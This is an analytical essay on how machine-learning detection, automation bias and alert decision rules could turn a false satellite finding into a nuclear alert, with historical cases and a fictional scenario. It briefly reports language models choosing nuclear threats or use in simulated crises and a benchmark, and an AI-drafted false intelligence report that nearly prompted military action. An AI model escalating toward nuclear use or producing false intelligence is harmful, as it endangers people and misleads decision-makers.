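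Qualifications tend to disappear as a text moves up to more senior readers. An analyst might write "software marked six vehicles as probable launchers, two of them partly hidden by trees". This becomes "six launchers have probably left their garages" in a summary and "six launchers out" on a briefing slide. None of the writers lied, but each had less space than the one before.

Something similar happened before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public version of the main estimate on Iraqi weapons had dropped phrases such as "we judge", along with some agencies' dissents. The Silberman–Robb commission found that the headlines and constant repetition in the president's daily briefings gave the impression of many reports where there were only a few sources. Publishing more often increases that risk. In 2025 Whitworth presented it as an achievement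 that NGA's key publication rates had risen nearly eightfold in three years. It may well be one, but readers who see so many more items need a way to tell which are new.

### Do people believe the machine?

People's trust in a false detection partly determines whether it becomes an intelligence judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite good reasons to doubt it. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice that would have helped.

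The largest experiment in a military setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's apparent confidence also mattered. The finding about people with a little knowledge suggests that a short introductory course for officers could make overtrust worse, though the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

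*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller pair of experiments in which volunteers saw a rapid series of aerial images and judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice was worthless. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell well below what they had managed alone. The volunteers were civilians who could see each image only briefly, whereas an imagery analyst can look again.

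Radiologists are a closer comparison, because they also search images for rare and ambiguous objects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
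|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time after an incorrect suggestion. Some of those errors would have occurred without any advice, since the groups also missed about a fifth of cases when the suggestion was correct, but the gap is still large. The run of ten correct answers at the beginning is worrying for an intelligence agency, because analysts would come to trust a detector that had been right about a garrison for months in the same way.

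Experts can also trust algorithms too little. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked 70 US government national security professionals and 301 members of the public to make forecasts, then revise them after receiving advice. The professionals gave an algorithm's advice less weight than the public did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Pierson writes that imagery analysts similarly treat automation as advisory even where it outperforms people, partly because they wonder what their own work is worth "if machines see first". She also thinks agencies hold AI to a higher standard than they hold analysts. In warning, such distrust could lead an analyst to dismiss a real dispersal that the software had found.

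An expert can make both mistakes at once. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without an AI prediction. The radiologists gave the prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, but they also treated the two as separate evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray. An imagery analyst who looks at the garrison, agrees with the detector and feels twice as sure would also be treating overlapping evidence as separate.

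None of these experiments tested nuclear-warning analysts, who work in teams, have days instead of seconds, and expect senior colleagues to question them. These conditions should reduce errors, but fatigue and fear of missing an attack would increase them. No published experiment has measured the net effect.

### Wrong findings that reached readers

The closest public example comes from spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report that circulated across the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false and someone had used AI to produce it, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relied on unnamed sources. The military had begun planning a response. The claim was about a ship's cargo, not the readiness of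 China's nuclear forces, but any move against the ship would have set two nuclear-armed states against each other. The report only had to look like other intelligence reports to create this risk, and the AI did not have to be connected to a weapon.

An older case of pattern-of-life analysis is SKYNET, a National Security Agency programme that searched Pakistani phone records for people who travelled and communicated like al-Qaeda couriers. The Intercept published slides about it in 2015. One of the highest-scoring results was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and a reporter who meets militants will travel and use the phone much as a courier does. The slide naming him also labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied, and listed his number on a terrorist watch list. He may therefore have been under suspicion before the software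 ran, in which case its score would have seemed to confirm a mistake people had already made.

No machine-learning error is publicly known to have entered an assessment of a country's nuclear forces. This is weak reassurance because such assessments are secret, and the US government took about 25 years to declassify most of its review of the 1983 war scare.

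## How an assessment leads to a higher alert level

An intelligence judgement changes an alert level only when someone with authority acts on it, and in the United States that person has not always been the president. In May 1960, after the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev walked out of a summit in Paris, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates raised the level from DEFCON 4 to 3 as a "prudent" move, according to Burr and Kimball. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld ordered DEFCON 3 on 11 September 2001. The order went out over a conference call at 10:43. The vice president then asked him to consult the president, and at 10:45 the people on the call were told to "hold off", but the order was back in force a minute later. The 9/11 Commission reported that Rumsfeld had checked the Pentagon's directives and concluded that he could give the order himself and then brief the president.

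No public American document appears to specify how much evidence an order to raise the alert level needs, and other nuclear-armed states publish even less. Smithsonian Magazine counts four known worldwide DEFCON increases, each for a different reason. A failed summit prompted the increase in 1960, Soviet missiles in Cuba the one in 1962, and fear that Soviet troops would join an Arab-Israeli war the one in 1973. In 2001, officials used DEFCON 3 as the quickest way to secure the perimeters of military bases, although the military knew that it was poorly suited to terrorism. President Nixon also secretly raised the readiness of nuclear forces in October 1969, hoping to worry Moscow into helping him with the Vietnam War. Public accounts of these orders mention no intelligence that a nuclear attack was coming, so an assessment can lead to an alert even if it falls well short of predicting an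 attack.

### How likely does an attack have to be?

A simple rule from decision theory shows why weak evidence can be enough. Suppose a leader must either raise the alert level or leave it alone. A needless alert costs L_false, and a missed attack costs L_miss. If the probability of an attack is p, the expected loss from raising the level is (1 − p) × L_false, and the expected loss from leaving it alone is p × L_miss. Raising it is the better choice when:

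p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

If a missed attack is 100 times worse than a needless alert, the threshold for raising the alert is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. If it is 1,000 times worse, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent. On the American scale of likelihood, a probability between 1 and 5 per cent is "almost no chance", so analysts could describe an attack that way and still give a leader grounds to raise the alert. Under this rule, a 1 per cent probability is enough to raise the alert in both cases, even though 99 out of 100 alerts at that probability would be needless.

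A leader who is already worried about an attack needs less evidence to raise the alert level. The five signs that exercises can also produce had a combined likelihood ratio of 50. In quiet times, with a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, they raise the probability of attack to 0.5 per cent, which is below the threshold. In a crisis, with a prior of 1 in 1,000, the same signs raise it to almost 5 per cent, and a single sign with a ratio of 10 would be just enough to reach the threshold.

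The rule's main flaw is that it treats the alert as having a fixed cost. An alert also changes what the other side sees and may do, and it can change what a country's own forces may do. A document at the National Archives describes how NORAD applies different rules of engagement at its DEFCONs 3, 2 and 1 from those in force in peacetime. Suppose a needless alert has some chance of starting a war as bad as the attack the leader fears. That chance adds to L_false and raises the threshold:

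| Chance that a needless alert starts a war | Probability of attack needed to justify an alert |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 9.9% |

Nobody can measure the chance in the left-hand column, but it is probably highest in a crisis, when the other side is also nervous. So a crisis makes an attack more likely and also makes being wrong about one more dangerous. A leader who uses the simple rule considers only the first effect.

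The rule also assumes that an alert would avert the whole loss from an attack. If it would avert only a tenth of that loss, the threshold rises from 1 to 9 per cent. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can retaliate without an alert, so it gains less from an alert than a country whose few launchers are kept in known garages. Horowitz (2026) similarly argues that the more confident a state is that it could strike back after an attack, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation.

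A third choice for leaders is to wait for more information. Ford, a former US special representative for nuclear nonproliferation, notes that proposals to take weapons off alert require weighing the value of deterrence against the risk of accidents. He suggests focusing instead on giving leaders more time to decide.

### Cuba, 1962

The intelligence behind the alert of October 1962 was unusually good. Aerial photographs accurately showed Soviet ballistic missile bases in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and American forces went on alert partly in case Moscow responded to the blockade. The State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 24* (1962) describes that morning's White House staff meeting. All forces were at DEFCON 3, and Strategic Air Command was due to move to DEFCON 2 at 10:00.

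The staff also discussed which ships the navy would stop. The *Kimovsk* was a likely choice because its 70-foot hatches were long enough for loading missiles, though they would also suit timber or large machinery. Kennedy's government could have sailors board the ship to find out what it carried, but a government can rarely inspect a launcher in a forest so directly.

The alert carried a risk of accidental war even though the assessment of the missiles was correct, and a better detector would not have reduced that risk. According to Burr and Kimball, neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted war, and fear of an accident or miscalculation pushed both towards a settlement. Katzenstein (2025) argues in *The Missiles of 1962* that many layers of both militaries could affect events, so a malfunction in either military could have started a nuclear war that neither leader chose.

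### The Middle East, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. By 24 October, a ceasefire had broken down and Israeli forces had surrounded Egypt's Third Army. At 21:35 that day, the Soviet ambassador in Washington gave Secretary of State Henry Kissinger a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Brezhnev proposed that American and Soviet forces enforce the ceasefire together. He said that if the United States refused, the Soviet Union would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

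Within an hour, Kissinger was meeting the defense secretary, the CIA director and Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Poole's official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1973–1976*, lists the signs that Moorer thought might point to a planned Soviet move. Seven airborne divisions were on continuous alert. The Soviet airlift had stopped abruptly, freeing aircraft that could carry troops to Cairo. Heavy shipping might already have delivered weapons for those troops. These signs were consistent with an intervention, but a country supplying an ally at war might also send many ships, pause its flights and keep paratroopers ready.

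The CIA's *DCI Briefing for 25 October WSAG Meeting* (1973), written the day before that crisis meeting, shows how much estimates of Soviet airlift capacity depended on assumptions. Soviet aircraft could in theory carry as many as 87,000 troops in one lift, but the CIA considered 25,000 to 35,000 realistic, without their divisions' equipment. Moving one division with everything it needed would normally take 300 flights. These figures don't show what Moscow intended to do.

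The officials set DEFCON 3 worldwide, moved aircraft carriers and alerted the 82nd Airborne Division. Poole gives several reasons. Kissinger believed that Moscow was taking advantage of the Watergate scandal because "we have no functional President". The best time for Soviet troops to land in Egypt was dawn, only a few hours away, so the officials had little time to wait for better evidence. Moorer had also warned that the Middle East was the worst place to fight the Soviet Union, and an alert let them oppose a landing without sending American troops to meet it.

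They also wanted Moscow to notice. Kissinger asked whether the order would mean recalling personnel, and Moorer replied that it would, so the alert would become public at once. Nixon later wrote that words were not enough and that "we needed action, even the shock of a military alert" (quoted in Nixon Foundation 2014), but Burr and Kimball say that he took no part in the decision because he was drunk. The threshold rule does not describe this motive well, because it treats an alert as protection against an attack, whereas these officials hoped the alert would change what the Soviet Union did.

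A suspected nuclear shipment may have added to the alarm. The United States had detected what seemed to be radiation from a Soviet freighter bound for Egypt. Acton and Blanchette (2019), in *The United States’ Nuclear and Non-Nuclear Weapons Are Dangerously Entangled*, blame an unreliable detector. They say Washington concluded, "almost certainly incorrectly", that the ship was carrying warheads, and raised the alert partly for that reason. Moorer's list in Poole's history does not include the warheads. But the historian Timothy Naftali, in an article republished as iNews Guyana's *CIA reveals its secret briefings to Presidents Nixon and Ford*, argues from declassified briefings that the freighter and two Soviet amphibious ships nearing Egypt worried both Kissinger and Nixon.

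The CIA set out the evidence on 30 October, after the alert had ended. The freighter, the *Mezhdurechensk*, had no record of carrying nuclear weapons and no naval escort, although it was sailing into a war zone. Moscow could have flown warheads in faster and more safely. But the ship had left the Black Sea after a very quick turnaround, and Egypt had Soviet Scud missiles that could carry nuclear or conventional warheads. *Soviet Nuclear Weapons in Egypt?* (CIA, 1973) concluded that the evidence did not yet make a "strong presumptive case". An analyst could have raised most of the objections before the alert, because they depended on how Moscow normally handled its weapons.

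The same Scuds may have led to an Israeli alert. Bergman, in *The Nuclear Secrets of the Yom Kippur War*, reports that American analysts studied aerial and satellite images and concluded that the missiles' vehicles were a kind used for nuclear-tipped missiles. An Israeli adviser recalled the Americans describing "essentially a Scud unit with nuclear warheads". Israel's chief of staff then ordered the deployment of Jericho missiles. The Department of Defense's *Multipolar Nuclear Dynamics in the Middle East* (2008) instead attributes the mistake to the Israelis, who it says misread what the Americans had told them. It is also uncertain whether the alert happened, and CNA (2013), an American research organisation, calls it "alleged". If Bergman is right, the analysts identified the vehicles correctly but wrongly inferred what the missiles carried.

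Historians have mostly judged the American alert harshly. In Bunk's *The Arab-Israeli War 50 Years Ago Brought Us Close to Nuclear Armageddon*, Naftali says that Kissinger "panicked", and the military analyst Michael O'Hanlon calls the decision "very questionable". Burr and Kimball consider Brezhnev's threat a bluff. US forces left DEFCON 3 on 25 and 26 October. Soviet troops never landed, but that does not show that the alert worked, because Moscow may never have planned to send them. The officials also had reason to fear missing an attack, because American intelligence had failed to predict the one on Israel eighteen days before the alert. Penney, in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, quotes an official review that found the intelligence conclusions "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong". Fear of missing another attack may well lead officials to order an alert on weaker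 evidence.

### Ukraine, 2022

Putin's public order for a "special regime of combat duty" in February 2022 was a more direct nuclear signal than Brezhnev's message. But the United States reported no significant change in Russia's forces and did not change its own alert level. The assessment behind that decision is still secret, so any account of the reasons for it is partly inference.

The threshold rule suggests some likely reasons. Putin might have given the same order whether he wanted to frighten NATO or was preparing to use a nuclear weapon, so the announcement alone had a fairly low likelihood ratio. An American alert could have provoked Moscow, and it would have added little protection because the United States already had missiles on alert and submarines at sea. Burr and Kimball add that nuclear threats have little credibility when carrying them out would be suicidal, but they warn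 that higher alert levels during the war would risk accidents and miscalculation.

In 1973 officials saw ambiguous military movements that seemed to fit the threat, faced a deadline a few hours away and wanted to send a signal. In 2022 no large movements accompanied Putin's announcement. A false report of launchers leaving several bases would have seemed to show such movements, and the announcement would have made the report easier to believe.

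### A fictional case: eleven lorries

In this invented case, two nuclear-armed countries, Westland and Eastland, are six days into a crisis over a collision between warships. Eastland is also replacing the heating pipes at three of its missile bases before winter. Eleven long lorries are taking away the old pipes, which look a little like missiles under their tarpaulins. Westland's leaders put the chance of an attack in the next three days at 1 in 1,000. They consider a missed attack 100 times worse than a needless alert, so their threshold for raising the alert level is a chance of about 1 in 100.

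1. Detection, 06:10. Clouds cover the bases, so Westland uses a radar satellite, which views them at an angle the detector rarely met in training. The detector has no category for pipe lorries and marks eleven launchers on the roads outside the gates. The mistake could stop here if the software refused to name vehicles at untested angles and reported "long vehicle, type unknown".

2. Comparison with normal activity, 06:15. The software flags all three bases because far more launchers than usual appear to be out. It does not check the garage doors, which have stayed shut all night. It also does not monitor the nearby army barracks where the same contractor is removing pipes. Either check would suggest an ordinary explanation.

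3. Indicator score, 06:20. The scoring program gives launchers leaving a base a likelihood ratio of 10. It multiplies the three ratios to get 1,000, which raises the probability of attack from 0.1 to 50 per cent. But one order, or one contract, can send vehicles out of all three bases on the same morning. A program that counted the three departures as one sign would report 1 per cent.

4. Analyst's check, 06:40. An analyst near the end of a night shift looks at the image with the word "launcher" already beside each vehicle, and agrees. A colleague who saw the image without labels might notice that the vehicles have no guards or command vehicles with them.

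5. All-source assessment, 07:15. Westland's radio interception agency has heard nothing from the missile crews, who normally talk to headquarters when they move. The draft assessment attributes this to radio silence before an attack, although the same analysts would have counted a burst of messages as a warning too. It also cites an ally's report of launchers on the move, which comes from the same detector and the same image. An editor who traced both reports to their source would find one piece of evidence, and the silence should count against an attack.

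6. Briefing, 08:00. The defence minister reads that eleven launchers have left three bases and that the chance of attack is about even. The page leaves out that the identification began with software, that radio intercepts do not support it, and that the sky should clear in time for an ordinary photograph at 11:30. Any of these facts would give the minister a reason to ask questions.

7. Decision, 08:30. The minister has the authority to raise the alert level by one step and does so. The last chance to prevent the alert is to wait three hours for the photograph.

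8. Correction, 11:30. The new image shows pipes sticking out from under a loose tarpaulin. The minister can cancel the order, but Westland's crews have already begun loading bombers in view of Eastland's satellites.

Even with the score in step 3 corrected, the decision could have depended on the detector's error rate, because the resulting 1 per cent probability of attack is almost exactly the leaders' threshold. Suppose launchers would leave all three bases before 90 per cent of attacks, but also on 9 per cent of crisis days without an attack, because of exercises or fear. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the ratio of 10, which assumes that the vehicles are launchers. If misread lorries produce the same report on another 6 per cent of days without an attack, the ratio falls to 6 and the probability of attack to 0.6 per cent. Westland would then keep its alert level unchanged.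 The minister could not make this calculation, because nobody had measured how often the detector mistook lorries for launchers during a crisis.

The wrong score also made a three-hour wait look too dangerous. Three hours is a twenty-fourth of the three days the leaders were worried about. If the risk were spread evenly, a 1 per cent chance of attack over three days would mean a 0.04 per cent chance during the wait, far below the threshold. The false score of 50 per cent would make it about 2 per cent, which seems to justify an immediate alert. The risk might be higher early on, since launchers that had already left might be about to fire. But even if the whole 1 per cent fell within those three hours, waiting would be about as good as raising the alert.

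### Wargames and tabletop exercises

Real alert decisions are too rare to show how machine findings affect them, so researchers use simulated crises. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran two tabletop exercises in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. As CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes, the players advised Green State, whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. CSIS randomly split the players into two groups with identical briefing packs, except that only one group was told how much AI Purple State used. Unknown to the players, Purple State followed a script and escalated in each of three rounds, from a crisis to limited strikes and then to conventional attacks on early-warning radars, satellites and bomber bases.

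The groups differed significantly in only one way. In the third round, players who did not know about Purple State's AI chose more aggressive conventional attacks, while the others preferred limited strikes that left a way out. The groups did not differ significantly in their mix of diplomatic, economic, informational and military responses, how forceful their first responses were, which parts of Purple State's military network they chose to attack, or how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

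CSIS concludes that the null results contradict the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but they are only weak evidence against it. With 14 or 15 players in each group, a standard test would reliably detect only very large differences, such as 25 per cent of one group and 75 per cent of the other making the same choice. The single positive result is also uncertain. If the researchers made six independent comparisons, the usual 5 per cent standard would give a 26 per cent chance of at least one false positive. CSIS says the study needs more observations and a wider range of players.

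The experiment also varied what players knew about the rival's AI, but not whether AI had helped produce their own intelligence, so it cannot show how they would have treated the report of eleven launchers. CSIS suggests some reason for optimism because wars are rare, so a model trained on past events would tend to predict more common outcomes. That might hold for a model trained on a realistic record of peace and war, but it would not apply to a detector trained on images of which one in five shows a launcher, or to a program that multiplies likelihood ratios as Westland's did.

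The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2024) combined interviews, panel discussions and a tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Participants discounted information from AI decision-support tools, and players in the exercise had more confidence in human sources. This distrust would make a false machine finding less likely to cause an alert, but it would also make a correct one less likely to be believed. People can discount a machine's advice only if they know it came from a machine, however. In the Westland case, the minister read an assessment written by analysts and had no reason to discount it as machine advice.

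The Institute for Security and Technology brought together more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society groups in Washington in April 2025. Its *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) used a scenario to discuss how AI in nuclear command systems might affect stability over the next five years. Discussions like this can uncover risks that planners have overlooked, but they do not measure how much AI changes a decision.

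The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that exercises and wargames are crucial because no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. It also warns that seemingly unrelated tools, including Project Maven's image recognition, can amplify other information that shapes nuclear decisions. Researchers could test this by giving experienced officials the same crisis and the same false report of launchers, while varying whether the report came from a person or a machine, whether the briefing revealed the source, and whether it gave the machine's error rate. They could count how many officials in each group raised the alert level and how many asked for another image. No public study appears to have done this with the people who advise on nuclear alerts.

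Simulations in which language models play the leaders test what a model chooses when researchers ask it to decide for a state. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) discusses an experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London in which three models played 21 simulated crises against one another. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. That figure does not predict what a president would do with a doubtful satellite report, because models made all the decisions.

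Such tests become more relevant if staff use language models to draft options for a leader. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 nuclear-policy scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. The researchers asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. A staff officer who asked one of these models the same question twice could therefore get two different recommendations.

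## How the adversary reacts, and when monitoring reassures

In the fictional Westland case, Eastland's satellites could see Westland's crews loading bombers before anyone realised that the supposed launchers were lorries. Eastland's analysts, who don't know about the mistake, see a rival readying nuclear bombers on the sixth day of a crisis, and their leaders may well send missile launchers into the forests for safety. By evening, Westland's satellites would then find real launchers on the roads outside the three bases, evidence that was missing in the morning and that Westland's own alert produced.

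This new evidence should barely change the estimated chance of an attack. The likelihood ratio of 10 for launchers leaving all three bases came from assuming that they would leave before 90 per cent of attacks, but on only 9 per cent of crisis days without an attack. Once Westland has raised its alert, Eastland might disperse its launchers on 80 per cent of such days, simply to protect them. The ratio is then about 1.1, and the chance of an attack stays at roughly 1 in 1,000. A program that still used 10 would raise the estimate to 1 in 100, Westland's threshold for raising the alert. A better detector would not prevent this error, because the people who set the ratios need to be told what Westland's own forces have done, and when.

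The false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 could have started a similar sequence. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to write the report, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). If American forces had boarded the ship, officials in Beijing would have had to guess why, and they probably would not have first suspected a language model's mistake.

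### A model of the loop

Suppose that Westland's mistaken alert has size s. Eastland responds with a fraction b of what it sees, and Westland responds with a fraction a of what it then sees Eastland do. Each full round is ab times the size of the one before, so Westland's total grows to:

s + abs + (ab)²s + … = s / (1 − ab)

This holds when ab is below 1. If ab is 1 or more, the rounds never get smaller and the total grows without limit.

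With a and b both at 0.8, an alert that begins with 10 bombers leads Eastland to move 8 launchers, to which Westland responds with about 6 more bombers. The exchange levels off at about 28 bombers and 22 launchers, so the first signal has nearly tripled. The growth gets much steeper as the fractions approach 1:

| Fraction with which each side responds | Final size of the first signal |
|---|---|
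| 0.5 | 1.3 times |
| 0.8 | 2.8 times |
| 0.9 | 5.3 times |
| 0.95 | 10.3 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Whether the exchange levels off depends only on the product of the two fractions, so one calm government can be enough. If Westland responded to every launcher with two bombers, the exchange would still level off as long as Eastland responded with fewer than one launcher for every two bombers. The product also determines whether cancelling the mistaken alert ends the exchange. If the product is below 1, both sides return to normal after the cancellation, provided that they stand down as readily as they stood up. The exchange continues if the product is above 1, because each side is already reacting to the other's real forces.

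Machine learning can change these fractions without any leader becoming more aggressive. If a detector labels the fuel tanker that travels with each launcher as a second launcher, it doubles the response to every real one. Accurate detection can also strengthen the feedback loop. If each government responded to 90 per cent of the movement it knew about and detected 60 per cent of the other's movements, the first signal would grow to 1.4 times its original size. If each detected 95 per cent, it would grow to 3.7 times its original size.

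The model ignores the differences between bombers and launchers and the limits on how many each country has. Alert levels go up in steps, so a small signal may have no effect and a slightly larger one may trigger a full alert. The formula also leaves out how long the loop takes, though leaders have time to telephone each other if it takes days rather than minutes. It assumes that each side responds with an alert, but a frightened government might attack instead. Nobody has measured a or b for any pair of countries, so the model can show what makes a crisis grow but cannot predict one.

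Alerts may also spread to other countries. The Foreign Policy Research Institute warned in 2020 of "ripple alerts" that extend beyond the region where a crisis began. It described a full dispersal of mobile missiles as a dangerous threshold that no country had yet crossed. It also expected weaker nuclear powers to move a few launchers so that a stronger country would notice and intervene. The model counts a bluff like this the same as any other movement, and the adversary may respond to it in the same way.

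### Why being watched can be alarming

For most of the nuclear age, officials believed that better information made a crisis safer. According to CSIS's *When is More Actually Less?*, accurate and early warning reduced miscalculation and gave leaders more time to decide. Older warning systems also operated from outside the adversary's territory, and adversaries did not find them especially threatening.

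Newer tools often have to get closer to their targets. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a CSIS report by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, discusses the American Global Hawk surveillance drone that Iran shot down in June 2019. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which US officials disputed. The United States reportedly planned strikes on Iranian military sites, and the president called them off at the last minute. Spying through computer networks raises a similar problem, because the techniques for breaking in are much the same whether the aim is to spy or to do damage. The victim may discover the intrusion during a crisis and have no way to tell which it is.

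A satellite that stays in orbit can also cause alarm, because an image that warns of a launcher's departure might also help someone aim at it. Hersman and colleagues give North Korea as an example. If its leaders suspected that the United States could track and destroy their mobile missiles, they might treat any American surveillance aircraft in their airspace as a threat, whatever its actual mission. They would then feel pressure to "use or lose" their nuclear weapons, even if the United States could not actually find the launchers.

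Small forces have the most to fear. Suppose an attacker has the same chance of finding and destroying each launcher, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one launcher survives to retaliate is then:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Force of 20 launchers | Force of 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 64% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 18% | 63% |

In practice, launchers would tend to be found or missed together. An attacker who had broken into the force's radio network might find nearly every launcher, then lose track of them all when the crews changed their codes. A government cannot be sure its own network is secure, so it may fear that nearly all its launchers have been found, even when the average odds of staying hidden look good.

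A government worried about these odds can disperse its launchers at the first sign of trouble, which may start the loop. It can also build more missiles or plan to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an incoming attack but before the warheads land. Launching on warning protects missiles in fixed silos but leaves only minutes to find out whether the warning is false.

### Are nuclear forces becoming easier to destroy?

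Countries have protected their nuclear weapons by putting them in hardened silos, hiding them and having many of them. The best-known argument that all three protections are weakening is Lieber and Press's *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons so that it cannot retaliate.

Lieber and Press's evidence is strongest for silos. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance today, according to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's summary of their argument. If an attacker aimed two such warheads at each of 200 silos and the warheads failed independently, about 166 silos would survive at the 1985 rate and about 2 at today's. For mobile missiles, Lieber and Press point to better radar satellites, drones and data processing, but acknowledge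 that finding hidden forces is still a major challenge. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid further cuts to its arsenal, because a smaller arsenal gives an attacker fewer targets. They accept that this could provoke arms races, but consider such races nearly inevitable because countries want the same sensors and precise weapons for conventional war.

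Snyder and Pelopidas, in *Correspondence* (2019), objected that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for thinking that American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. If those submarines can still hide, an attack that destroyed every American silo would still bring retaliation. The objection applies less to a country with few missile submarines or none.

Other critics doubt that finding a launcher is enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz notes that an attacker would have to track all the launchers at once, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. At 20 kilometres an hour, a launcher could travel 10 kilometres in the half-hour that an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. Horowitz argues that an attacker would probably hesitate because so much could go wrong. He adds that the danger would increase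 if AI, batteries, communications and weapons improved faster than most experts assume. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* predicts that AI-assisted research will make a disarming attack more feasible by the mid-2030s. Software could advance that fast, but an attacker would also need enough satellites and missiles, which take years to build.

A third group thinks that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes this as the optimistic end of the debate. The table supports this view for larger forces. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would still leave an average of five intact.

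These objections are good reasons for an attacker to hold back. A government that fears an attack can take less comfort from them, because it cannot know whether its adversary finds them convincing. The resulting worry, as the American think tank Defense Priorities summarises it, is that smaller nuclear states have an incentive to "go early and go massively" before they lose the ability to retaliate. That incentive depends on what the weaker side believes about the stronger side's sensors, so exaggerated claims about AI could strengthen it.

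### What Chinese military researchers fear

China's arsenal has grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to an estimated 620 today, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026). Since 2020 China has built some 320 silos in three desert fields, and the US Defense Department says the country has begun to build a launch-on-warning capability. Some American officials think China wants parity with the United States or a force with which to coerce its neighbours. Zhang, who relies on Chinese-language sources, attributes the growth mainly to China's fear that American weapons and missile defences could leave it unable to retaliate.

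If Zhang's dates are right, AI cannot have started China's build-up. He dates the decision on its scale to Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016, before most of the recent progress in machine learning. The Foreign Policy Research Institute had speculated in 2020 that China was expanding its forces because it understood how effective AI-directed searches had become. Zhang expects the extent of the expansion to depend heavily on which counterforce weapons and missile defences the United States builds, so AI may still affect how far it goes.

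According to *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), Chris Buckley of The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies. The researchers warned that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could shorten its nuclear decision process from between 15 and 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". This is a Chinese estimate of what might become possible, not an American plan, but Chinese planners who believed it would have a reason to speed up their own response.

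One of the studies, published by two Chinese military institutes in 2026, examines how AI could amplify false data, according to Noude (2026) in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch. Noude points out that the review documents fears and forecasts but does not show that AI can already find China's missiles. It also includes no official statement from Beijing. Researchers who want funding for better defences also have a reason to emphasise the threat.

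*Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom's analysis for the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, examines how China might handle a false launch warning. China has both infrared satellites and large radars, so it could follow the American rule that two kinds of sensor must agree, but Richter and Tom think it probably has no such requirement. Chinese researchers have concentrated on fusion, in which software combines readings from many sensors into a single assessment.

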